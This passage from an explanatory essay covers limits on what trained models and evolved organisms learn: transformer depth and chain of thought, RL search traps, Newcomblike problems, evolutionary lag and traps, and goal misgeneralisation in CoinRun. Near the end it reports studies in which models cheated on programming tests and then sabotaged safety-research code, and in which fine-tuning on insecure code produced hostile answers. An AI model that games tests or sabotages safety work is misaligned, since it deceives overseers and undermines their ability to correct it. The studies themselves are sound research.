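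*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit of this kind for chains of lookups. Suppose a prompt contains three tables, which list employees' managers, managers' offices and offices' phone numbers. To find the number for Ann's manager, the model must look up the manager, then the office, then the number. In the proof, the tables appear in reverse order, so the positions that hold the managers' offices come too early to receive the manager's name, and the model can't combine the tables in advance.

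The theorem covers prompts of *n* tokens and models with *L* layers. It shows that such a model cannot reliably complete *L* lookups if

*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

Here *H* is the number of attention heads in a layer (the components that fetch information from other positions), *d* is the size of each head and *p* is the number of bits of precision. With *L* layers, the model's width must therefore grow as a power of the prompt's length, whereas with *L* + 1 layers it need only grow as a power of the logarithm of that length, which is far slower.

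The proof assumes no unproved conjecture, but the bound applies only at sizes far beyond practical ones. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even if *H* × *d* × *p* were only 10,000, the theorem would not apply until the prompt reached 10^1024 tokens. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) likewise notes that the bound describes what happens as prompts grow without limit, which leaves open whether it matters for ordinary benchmarks.

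The result changes if the model writes intermediate results, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes an input to the next pass, so a model that writes down the manager's name can use it to look up the office. Chen and colleagues show that with *L* such steps, a single-layer transformer can complete all *L* lookups.

How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analysed a slightly modified transformer. The chain adds little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that updates its state after each symbol it reads. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems an ordinary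 computer can solve in polynomial time.

### How the limit shows up in experiments

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the limit on a task equivalent to tracking the rotations of a dodecahedron, which has 60 orientations that look alike. The model receives a list of *n* rotations and has to name the final orientation. A random guess is right 1.7% of the time.

Small four-layer transformers trained to write the running result after every rotation were right every time for up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the finished chain of results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, so the accuracy depended on the content of the chain rather than the extra tokens.

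The researchers also trained models to answer without a chain, and gave them the correct running result at every position during training. Depth then decided how far the models could get:

| Layers | Rotations tracked correctly in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

In theory, no fixed number of layers is enough for this task as the list grows, but the proof depends on an unproved conjecture about circuits. A single pass is equivalent to a circuit whose depth does not grow with its input. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has proved that such circuits cannot solve every problem solvable in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe they cannot, and the small models behaved as expected if this is true.

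*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds for full-sized models on the number of basic operations that can follow one another in a single pass. For Google's Gemma 3 27B at its maximum text length, the bound is 11,662, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20. If a task needs a longer sequence of operations than that, the model has to put some of its intermediate results into its chain of thought. Because 11,662 is only an upper bound, it doesn't show that the model can make good use of that many steps.

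A chain of thought makes some answers possible without making them likely. He and colleagues gave the rotation task in ordinary language to Qwen3-32B, a model with openly available weights. With its full chain, the model was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight, but without the chain it was never right more than 3% of the time. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports that a chain lowered a smaller Qwen model's score by 28.7 percentage points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, even though the paper classes that benchmark as one that should need more than a single pass.

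### Solutions that training does not find

A model can fail at a task that its architecture can perform. He and colleagues used another task with 60 possible answers, which a circuit of fixed depth can in theory get right every time. Models trained without a chain of thought were right 25% of the time on inputs of 128 elements. They had learned the part of the calculation in which order does not matter, which narrows the 60 answers to four, and guessed among them.

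Training probably also explains why models whose chain recorded only every second rotation, or fewer, did no better than guessing. A four-layer model could track about 30 rotations in one pass when it had the correct result at every position, so it should have been able to combine two rotations per step. He and colleagues present the result as evidence that a chain has to grow with the input, but a chain that records every second rotation does grow with the input.

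Search is harder still in reinforcement learning, because an agent has to come across a good sequence of actions before training can reinforce it. Suppose an agent first chooses between A and B. A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. B leads to nine more choices between two options, and gives a reward of 10 if all nine are correct and nothing otherwise. The best policy chooses B and gets all nine right, for a reward of 10. But an agent that chooses at random after B gets all nine right with probability (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, so its expected reward from B is 10 ÷ 512, or about 0.02, compared with 1 from A.

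Policy-gradient methods, such as the REINFORCE algorithm described earlier, change the policy in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. If *p* is the probability of choosing A and *q* is the probability of getting each later choice right, the expected reward is

*J* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 10*q*⁹

Suppose a separate weight controls the log-odds of each choice. The slope of *J* is then *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 10*q*⁹) for the weight that favours A, and (1 − *p*) × 10*q*⁹(1 − *q*) for each weight that favours a correct later choice. At the start, *p* and *q* are both 0.5, so the slopes are 0.245 and 0.005. The agent therefore shifts towards A about 50 times as fast as it improves at each later choice.

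B becomes the better first move only when 10*q*⁹ is greater than 1, so *q* must be above 77%. But as the agent shifts towards A, it tries B less often and gets less practice at the later choices. If training followed the exact slope in very small steps, *q* would eventually reach 77%, but by then the agent would choose B only about once in 100 billion episodes. In any realistic training run, it would settle on A and earn 1.

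The best policy here is only ten fixed choices, so more capacity would not help. A somewhat longer run of the same kind would not help either, but a different search method would. For instance, developers could start some episodes just before the last choice, where a random guess earns 5 on average. Once the agent has learned that choice, they could start one choice earlier, where a guess again earns 5 on average, and continue back to the first. They could also reward partial progress. A later section discusses inner rewards that compensate for limits in a similar way. The example does not discount later rewards, so the failure also differs from the short-horizon bias that can affect learned optimisers.

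### A preference for simple features

Several functions may fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent tends to find simple ones first, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues tested it with pictures made of two halves. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half indicated the class, but the digits are much easier to tell apart than the vehicles.

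Several standard image networks learned to classify the pictures almost perfectly. When the researchers randomly swapped the digits between test pictures, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Swapping the photographs made almost no difference, so the networks had learned to use the digits and ignore the photographs.

This does no harm as long as the digits always identify the class. But Shah and colleagues also found networks that relied on the simplest feature even though more complex features predicted the class better. Simplicity bias can therefore raise a model's loss even on the kind of data it was trained on.

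By 2025 researchers generally accepted that models have a bias towards simple solutions, but saw it as both helpful and harmful. Maier and colleagues link it both to shortcuts, such as recognising insects by the leaves around them, and to general mechanisms that help models handle new cases. In the same year, Damien Teney and colleagues changed the activation function, the simple formula that each unit in a network applies to its input. The best function they found for image tasks was close to the standard ones, so the usual bias suited those tasks. Functions that favoured more complex solutions worked better on some other tasks, including those with tables of data and those where models can easily learn shortcuts.

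The 25% result that He and colleagues reported in 2026 fits the same pattern, since the models learned the part of the task that requires only counting. However, their experiment did not test whether simplicity bias explains the result.

### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also make a network worse at learning, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object in ImageNet photographs, and each network kept most of its weights from one task to the next. Accuracy was as high as 89% on an early task but had fallen to 77% by the 2,000th. A linear network does about as well, so the deep network had lost the benefit of its extra layers.

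The researchers measured how well the network learned each new task, not how well it remembered old ones, so the decline is different from forgetting. More data of the same kind does not solve the problem, because the network has become worse at learning from it. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a very small share of the least-used units to random weights.

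In 2025, researchers were still investigating why networks lose plasticity. Hongyao Tang and colleagues linked the loss in reinforcement learning to churn, which occurs when an update based on some examples also changes the network's output on others. Reducing churn helped their agents keep learning. The evidence for plasticity loss is strongest in networks that learn one task after another. It does not show that a language model loses plasticity during a single training run on well-mixed data.

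### When the environment responds to the policy

The usual theory of reinforcement learning assumes that rewards depend on what an agent does, not on what it was likely to do. That assumption can fail when other people or programs can predict the agent. For example, an experiment might randomly choose each day whether a self-driving car drives carefully or aggressively. If other drivers can't tell which to expect, careful driving may look clearly better. But once thousands of these cars are on the road and everyone knows that they always give way, other drivers may start to cut them off.

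*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how value-based agents learn. These agents keep an estimate of the future reward from each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. The rules for updating the estimates work well when the environment responds only to actions.

A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is one of the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based agent's estimates become accurate when its policy settles, and it chooses the action with the highest estimate more and more reliably, then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. If the policy were not ratifiable, some other action would have a higher expected reward. The agent's estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would switch.

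Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, shows how costly this can be. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor samples an action from the agent's policy and puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if that action is one-boxing.

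If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the opaque box contains $1,000,000*p* on average. One-boxing therefore pays 1,000,000*p*, and two-boxing pays 1,000,000*p* + 1,000.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

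For any given policy, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, so always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. If the agent's policy settles, it settles on always two-boxing and earns $1,000, whereas always one-boxing would earn $1,000,000.

In the hawk-dove game, we judged behaviour against the best response to what rivals do. Here the agent's policy determines what the predictor does, so the individual optimum is the policy with the highest average payoff, not the action that pays best once the boxes are filled. One-boxing is better by this standard, although philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should two-box.

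Exploration would have helped the agent with the nine choices, but it makes things worse here. An agent that always one-boxes would not discover the extra $1,000, so it could go on earning $1,000,000. Bell and colleagues prove that without continued exploration, an agent's final policy need only meet the weaker condition that all the actions it takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition.

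Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods for later work, but a calculation suggests that plain REINFORCE has the same problem. If a weight controls the log-odds of one-boxing, and *p* is the probability of one-boxing, the average update is proportional to −1,000*p*(1 − *p*), which pushes the agent towards two-boxing. The slope of the policy's average reward is 999,000*p*(1 − *p*), which has the opposite sign. More capacity or a longer run would not correct this, because the update rule leaves out the policy's effect on the predictor.

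### Environments in which learning never settles

A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment changes smoothly with the agent's policy, but an agent may be unable to reach it. In a problem called Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death chooses a city by sampling the agent's policy. The agent earns 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. The city it chooses less often is safer. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average.

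An epsilon-greedy agent, a common kind of value-based agent, takes the action with the highest estimated value except for a small and shrinking share of random choices. It always favours one city strongly, so it can never settle on an even mix. A softmax agent can mix more evenly because the probability of each action rises smoothly with its estimated value. Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy in this version is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The agents reliably found this policy if they shifted slowly enough from random choices towards the action with the highest estimated value.

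Even softmax agents fail in some environments. Bell and colleagues designed one with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time. Close to that policy, an action gives more reward when the agent chooses it more often, so any small imbalance tends to grow and move the agent away from the policy. They proved that, under mild conditions on how it learns, a softmax agent's policy almost surely never converges.

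Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses its actions with the agent's own probabilities, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −10. Epsilon-greedy agents kept switching between the three actions, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues believe that neither these agents nor slowly cooling softmax agents can settle in this game, but they have not proved it.

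### Infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presents an agent that avoids the trap in Newcomb's problem by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about the world a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also leave some hypotheses without probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best expected reward in the worst case among those hypotheses.

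Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one, with a predictor of accuracy *α*. The predictor expects one-boxing with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + 1 − *α*, so the agent's average reward is

10 × [*p*(2*α* − 1) + 1 − *α*] + (1 − *p*)

This rises with *p* if 10(2*α* − 1) is greater than 1, so *α* must be above 0.55. In the experiments, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it, as it should. With the original payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxing would be better at any accuracy above 0.5005.

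This experiment is only a partial reply to Bell and colleagues, because the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance and had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it scored policies, and any planner that knew the same facts and scored policies by their average reward would also one-box. The experiment does not show that an agent could discover the value of one-boxing from experience.

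Aryal and colleagues did test learning in a different problem, where the environment does not respond to the policy. An agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays more often. In risky worlds, the agent occasionally loses 1,000 on the better-paying machine. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent assumed that only 1% were, it had such a loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent that assumed the correct share of risky worlds did as well as the infra-Bayesian one.

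Planning for the worst case lowered the agent's total when the worst case was rare. With only 1% of worlds risky, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell 39.6 points short of the best possible total, while a Bayesian agent with the correct assumption fell 0.4 points short.

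## Check whether the environment has changed

Gannets normally lay one egg, but they can hatch and rear two when an experimenter adds a second. Dawkins reports the ornithologist David Lack's explanation that the one-egg clutch evolved when food was scarcer and the birds have not had time to change. If Lack was right, laying one egg was once optimal for a gannet, and we don't need to assume a genetic barrier or bodily limit to explain why it no longer is.

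Training likewise fits a model to the situations in its training data. If conditions change, behaviour can lag behind an optimum that keeps shifting, follow a cue that no longer predicts what it used to, or competently pursue the wrong goal. The individual is either an organism, judged by its own expected number of offspring, or a trained model, judged by how much of the intended reward it earns in the new situations.

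### Lagging behind a steady change

Biologists study the first of these failures with the *moving-optimum model*, which Michael Lynch and Russell Lande developed in the early 1990s. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain how it works. The best value of a trait, such as the date on which a bird lays, moves by an amount *k* every generation. *G* is the additive genetic variance of the trait, the part of its variation that offspring reliably inherit. *V* is the width of stabilising selection, which is large if fitness falls only slowly as the trait departs from its best value. When the population's average is a distance *L* from the optimum, mean fitness is multiplied by

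e^(−*L*² ÷ 2*V*)

The logarithm of this factor has a slope of *L* ÷ *V*, and the average trait moves by *G* times that slope in each generation. A population close to the optimum therefore hardly evolves, and the gap widens. As it widens, selection gets stronger, until the population moves as fast as the optimum does. At that point *GL* ÷ *V* = *k*, so the steady lag is

*L* = *kV* ÷ *G*

*Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* gives the same formula and credits it to Lynch and Lande. Some versions add *G* to *V*, which would lengthen the lags below by 2.5%. With *V* at 20 and *G* at 0.5, the results are:

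| Movement of the optimum per generation | Steady lag | Loss of fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 33% |

A tenfold increase in speed reduces fitness about 80 times as much, because the loss depends on the square of the lag. If a perfectly adapted animal would leave 1.5 surviving offspring, an animal in the fastest case leaves 1.5 × 0.67, or almost exactly one. If the change were any faster, the population would shrink. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that such a population usually has plenty of genetic variance when the decline begins. It dies out because all its members, even the best adapted, have low fitness.

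Weak selection makes the lag more dangerous. If *V* is 80 instead of 20, each small error reduces fitness less, but at a speed of 0.1 the lag grows to 16 and the population loses 80% of its fitness. But populations under weak selection tend to have more genetic variance, which can offset this.

The lag also takes time to build up. In the example, selection closes 2.5% of the gap per generation, so after ten generations at the fastest speed the lag is only about 0.9, although it will eventually approach 4. Researchers running a short study could easily mistake this small early lag for successful adaptation.

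Two assumptions make the model overestimate the rate of change a population can survive. The first is that selection keeps getting stronger as the population falls further behind the optimum. Garnier, Cotto and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation to a changing environment*, show that if selection instead weakens far from the optimum, the population collapses abruptly once the change is too fast. The strength of selection then has a maximum, and the population cannot evolve faster than *G* times that maximum. The second assumption, made in recent versions for asexual organisms, is that the population is infinite and so always contains individuals with the best trait. Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of the fittest*, simulated finite asexual populations and found that rapid change could eliminate those individuals. Even the fittest survivor was then below the optimum, and the populations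 collapsed at slower rates of change than the infinite model predicts. This did not happen in their simulated sexual populations.

### Measured lags

Winter moth caterpillars eat young oak leaves. In the Netherlands, warmer winters caused the eggs to hatch more than ten days before the oak buds opened. van Dis, Sieperda and colleagues (2023), in *Phenological mismatch affects individual fitness and population growth in the winter moth*, measured the effects of this mismatch by hatching eggs from wild females at different times. About 40% of the caterpillars that hatched on the day of budburst survived, but only two of the 126 that went without food for four days did. About 60% of those that hatched slightly after budburst survived, but they weighed less when they pupated, which usually means fewer eggs later.

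Within about a decade, the response of the moths' eggs to temperature changed genetically, and the ten-day gap between hatching and budburst narrowed. This change was much faster than the one in the numerical example, as we would expect when hatching a few days too early or too late is so often fatal.

The best evidence of a lasting lag in birds is a meta-analysis by Radchuk, Reed and colleagues (2019), *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*. Its 71 studies of selection covered 17 species, nearly all of them birds. Breeding and other seasonal events had moved earlier as temperatures rose, but selection still favoured earlier timing. Animals one standard deviation earlier than average had about 16% higher relative fitness. The strength of selection showed no trend over the years, which is what a constant lag would produce.

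That 16% may overstate what an individual would gain by breeding earlier, because birds in good condition may both breed early and raise more young. Radchuk and colleagues also estimated that 9 of 13 species lagged far enough behind the optimum to decline, if fitness falls slowly with distance from it. They had to use values from other species for how quickly fitness falls, so this result is much less secure than the evidence that selection for earlier timing persists.

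Some populations keep up with a changing environment. *Phenological plasticity enables thermal homeostasis in a wild bird population* used data from more than 12,000 breeding attempts by great tits. Over six decades, the local climate warmed by almost 2°C, but the birds shifted their breeding 16.5 days earlier and so still bred at about the same temperatures. They also bred most successfully at those temperatures.

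Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of one genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) added it to the moving-optimum model. If the best laying date moves five days per degree and each bird already adjusts by four, genetic evolution has to supply only the remaining day per degree. In the numerical example, that would cut the lag from 4 to 0.8 and the loss of fitness from 33% to 1.6%. Plasticity is not always enough, even in the same species. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a study of Dutch great tits which predicted that, despite plasticity, warming would move laying dates and the caterpillar peak apart at close to the fastest rate the population could survive.

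In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) simulated about 120,000 populations of 1,000 organisms, with characteristics drawn from measurements of wild species. Only 5.1% of the populations tracked the moving optimum for the full 240,000 generations. The results suggest that populations can keep up with an optimum that moves by at most 2–4% of a trait's standard deviation per generation, whereas earlier work had put the limit nearer 10%. If the non-genetic variance in the numerical example is 1, its slowest and fastest speeds are 0.8% and 8% of a standard deviation. Pagel and colleagues also warn that a trait in a wild population can move steadily in the right direction while falling further behind the optimum.

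### Cues that have lost their meaning

Many insects steer by keeping a fixed angle to the moon or the sun. These are so far away that their rays are practically parallel, so an insect that keeps the light at 30° to its path flies straight. Near a candle the rays spread out, and the same rule makes the insect spiral into the flame. Dawkins offers this as a hypothesis about moths. If it is correct, the moth is following its old rule perfectly, and a small shift in some average trait would not help.

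An *evolutionary trap* exists when a once-reliable cue leads an animal to prefer an option that lowers its fitness. If the option is a place to live or breed, biologists usually call it an *ecological trap*. The best-documented examples are insects that breed in water. Light reflected from water is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* notes that insects have long used this polarisation to find places to feed, mate and lay eggs. Asphalt, glass and black plastic polarise light in the same way. According to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, insects lay their eggs on such surfaces and the eggs die.

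In 2010 Gábor Horváth and colleagues tested solar panels in the field. At the angle where polarisation is strongest, the panels polarised nearly 100% of the light they reflected, compared with 30–70% for typical water. Mayflies and several other groups tried to lay eggs over the panels more often than over less polarising surfaces, including water. Adding white borders and grids, which do not polarise light, made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive.

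*Pollution impacts on water bugs (Nepomorpha, Gerromorpha)* cites an estimate that ten hectares of black plastic sheeting can kill one ton of aquatic insects in one summer day, or about ten grams per square metre.

Whether the old rule is still the best available depends on how common the trap is. Suppose solar panels make up 10% of the shiny surface in an area, and an insect is five times as likely to choose a given patch of panel as the same area of water. It then loses 36% of its eggs to panels (0.5 ÷ 1.4), but only 5% if panels make up 1% of the surface. At 1%, an insect with eyes good enough to tell the two apart would be worse off if having those eyes reduced the number of eggs it laid by more than 5%. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) describes a model in which traps do most harm when they are common, very attractive and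 very damaging.

### Which populations escape a trap

An animal can learn to escape a trap if it survives its first mistake and gets another chance. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that animals can't learn to escape some traps because they make the choice only once in their lives. A mayfly that lays all its eggs on a road has no second chance, so only selection on later generations can change the behaviour.

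A trap's stability also depends on how animals acquire their habitat preferences. *Trapped by habitat choice*, an evolutionary experiment published in 2020, concludes that a trap can be very stable if genes fix the preference. The trap is weaker if young animals come to prefer the habitat they grew up in, because a few will end up in the better habitat by accident, and their offspring will prefer it and multiply faster than the rest.

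A population also needs some members that still use an alternative. In 2018, Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan described an isolated population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly in Nevada. Cattle ranching had introduced a European plantain on which the caterpillars survived better than on their traditional food plant, and the females evolved to lay their eggs only on the plantain. When the cattle left in 2005, tall grass grew around the plantains and cooled them, and the butterflies died out. The population had adapted quickly and well, but in doing so it had lost the variation in plant choice that could have saved it. Butterflies that used the traditional plant recolonised the meadow in 2013–14.

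People can also make the cue reliable again. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports field experiments in which solar-panel covers with the microscopic texture of rose petals attracted almost no horseflies or mayflies.

### CoinRun and the wrong target

Contraception and modern diets, covered in a later section, also raise the question of what an individual is pursuing when its surroundings change. In machine learning, *goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021).

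Researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. After training, the researchers placed it at random.

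The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin. To find out what they were aiming for, the researchers made it possible to pass through the end wall. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and every time they went through it and kept moving right. "Move right" therefore describes their behaviour better than "go to the wall" or "get the coin".

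This claim means only that the network behaved as if it had a single goal. Inside the network, one part, the actor, chose the moves, and another, the critic, estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was next to the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, and no single goal explained both.

An agent that pursues its old goal in a new place has a different problem from one that simply fails there. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two in a small grid world by testing whether an agent's path was better explained by heading for some square or by following an arbitrary rule. They found a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 7% for the path of an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. The method requires a list of possible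 goals, so it is hard to apply outside such simple worlds.

### Why good behaviour in training cannot settle the matter

The reason is simple to prove. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of meeting situation *x* in training, and let *ℓ*(*π*, *x*) be the loss there if the model follows policy *π*. Training tries to minimise the expected loss

*L*(*π*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × *ℓ*(*π*, *x*)

where the sum covers every possible situation. If *x* never occurs in training, *P*(*x*) is zero, and nothing the policy does there can change *L*. Any two policies that agree wherever *P*(*x*) is above zero have exactly the same expected loss, even if they do opposite things everywhere else. With only 20 unseen situations and two possible actions in each, about a million policies (2²⁰) are tied.

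More data of the same kind does not break the tie, so this problem differs from the estimation error in the previous section. Testing on new levels does not break it either if the coin is always on the right in those levels too. Situations that are rare but not absent have a weak influence. If one level in 1,000 has its coin somewhere else, an agent that always misses that coin loses only 0.1% of its reward.

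The same argument applies to the mayflies. Before people built roads, "fly to water" and "fly to strongly polarised light" led to the same places, so selection could not favour one rule over the other.

A model's behaviour in new situations therefore also depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of its architecture and training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others. For example, suppose that, before training, a network is nine times as likely to learn "move right" as "get the coin". Levels with the coin on the right fit both rules equally well, so after a million of them the odds are still nine to one. If the next level has the coin elsewhere, and the successful play in it is nine times as probable under "get the coin", the odds become even. A second such level makes them nine to one in favour of "get the coin". Gradient descent does not literally calculate these odds,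 but it too needs examples on which the two rules differ.

Langosco and colleagues also observed the bias directly. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the training reward had not favoured colour over shape. In addition to the simplicity bias described in the previous section, the researchers expect a bias towards substitutes that provide feedback more often than the real goal. In another of their games, agents earned rewards by opening chests, which required keys. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them when there were twice as many keys as chests, long after they had enough.

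### Does varied training remove the problem?

Some evidence supports the objection that CoinRun's training was too narrow and that a model with wide enough experience would learn the right goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find coins anywhere in it.

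But the original training was already varied. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, followed the same design and used 100,000 different levels and 200 million time steps. The levels varied in their obstacles but not in the position of the coin. Training can also fail when the target's position does vary. In one maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the target, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in the top right corner. The agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer reliably earned the reward.

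Developers can instead change how training weighs the situations it includes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training, which maximises average reward, with minimax training, which minimises the largest expected *regret*. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. Suppose "move right" earns the full reward in 99.9% of levels and nothing in the rest, while a coin-seeker earns 98% of the full reward in every level. Ordinary training favours "move right" because its average is higher, at 99.9%. Minimax training favours the coin-seeker because its largest regret is 2%, compared with 100% for "move right".

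The paper supports this reasoning with a proof and experiments, but reports that current versions of the method do not prevent goal misgeneralisation in every case. The method also needs levels where the two goals call for different behaviour. If the level generator can only put coins on the right, both policies have low regret on every level, and the method still cannot favour one over the other.

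So the objection holds only for variety that separates the intended goal from its substitutes. Developers can list the likely substitutes in a simple game and vary each one, but nobody has a complete list for a general-purpose assistant.

### Evidence from language models

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. The effect almost disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same. The code alone was consistent with both helping with the request and harming the user, and the surrounding words largely determined which the model learned.

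*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, alongside goal misgeneralisation. The two are loosely related because both involve behaviour that training did not specify, but a model that gives hostile answers is not necessarily pursuing any goal.

A study that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025 comes closer to ordinary practice. They gave models information about how to cheat on the tests in programming tasks, then trained them on such tasks from the company's real training. The cheating earned high reward, so it was not goal misgeneralisation, but the models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in other situations. When asked to work on code for safety research, one of these models tried to sabotage it about 12% of the time.

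In their tests of remedies, safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. This last method, *inoculation prompting*, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90% even though the model still cheated. It seems to work because, like the security class in Betley's experiment, it makes a harmless explanation of the rewarded behaviour fit the training data better. Good behaviour in chats was poor evidence of how the model would behave as an agent, even without strategic good behaviour during training, which a later section examines.

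Developers have also tried rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step individually. This evidence does not show that such rewards would detect an agent that performs every step correctly but pursues the wrong objective. This limitation matters more in long tasks, where a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions before anybody notices.

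## Check whether a different inner goal serves the outer objective better

The CoinRun agents learned to move right because their training levels did not distinguish that goal from reaching the coin. But an inner objective can also differ from the outer one because the outer process has worked well. An animal or program with a short life, a poor memory or little ability to plan may score higher on the outer objective if it pursues a different goal. The individual here is a single animal or learning agent, which can be judged by its expected score on the outer objective or by how well it satisfies its own inner objective.

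### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of an agent's reward signal as a search problem. The best reward function for a given agent is

*r*\* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)]

This means the reward function *r* that gives the highest expected fitness. The problem has four parts:

- **The fitness function**, *F*, scores a whole lifetime, *h*. The score might be the number of offspring or the amount of food eaten.
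- **The distribution of environments** gives the probability that the agent will live in each possible environment.
- **The space of reward functions** contains every reward signal that the agent could use. One of them simply copies fitness, for example by giving one point per meal.
- **The search** lets the agent learn under different reward functions and keeps the one whose learner has the highest average fitness.

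The space of rewards includes the one that copies fitness, so the best reward in the space does at least as well as that one. The best reward can do better if the agent learns or plans imperfectly.

In one experiment, a simulated agent lived in a grid with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, though, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions and measured fitness by the number of meals.

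The best reward function made hunger slightly less unpleasant whenever a box was half-open. This led the agent to play with the boxes while they were empty, so it already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared. It then ran back and forth between the two boxes, whereas an agent whose reward depended only on eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Agents with some other reward functions opened the boxes even more often but spent too little time eating.

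### A forager that cannot see its food

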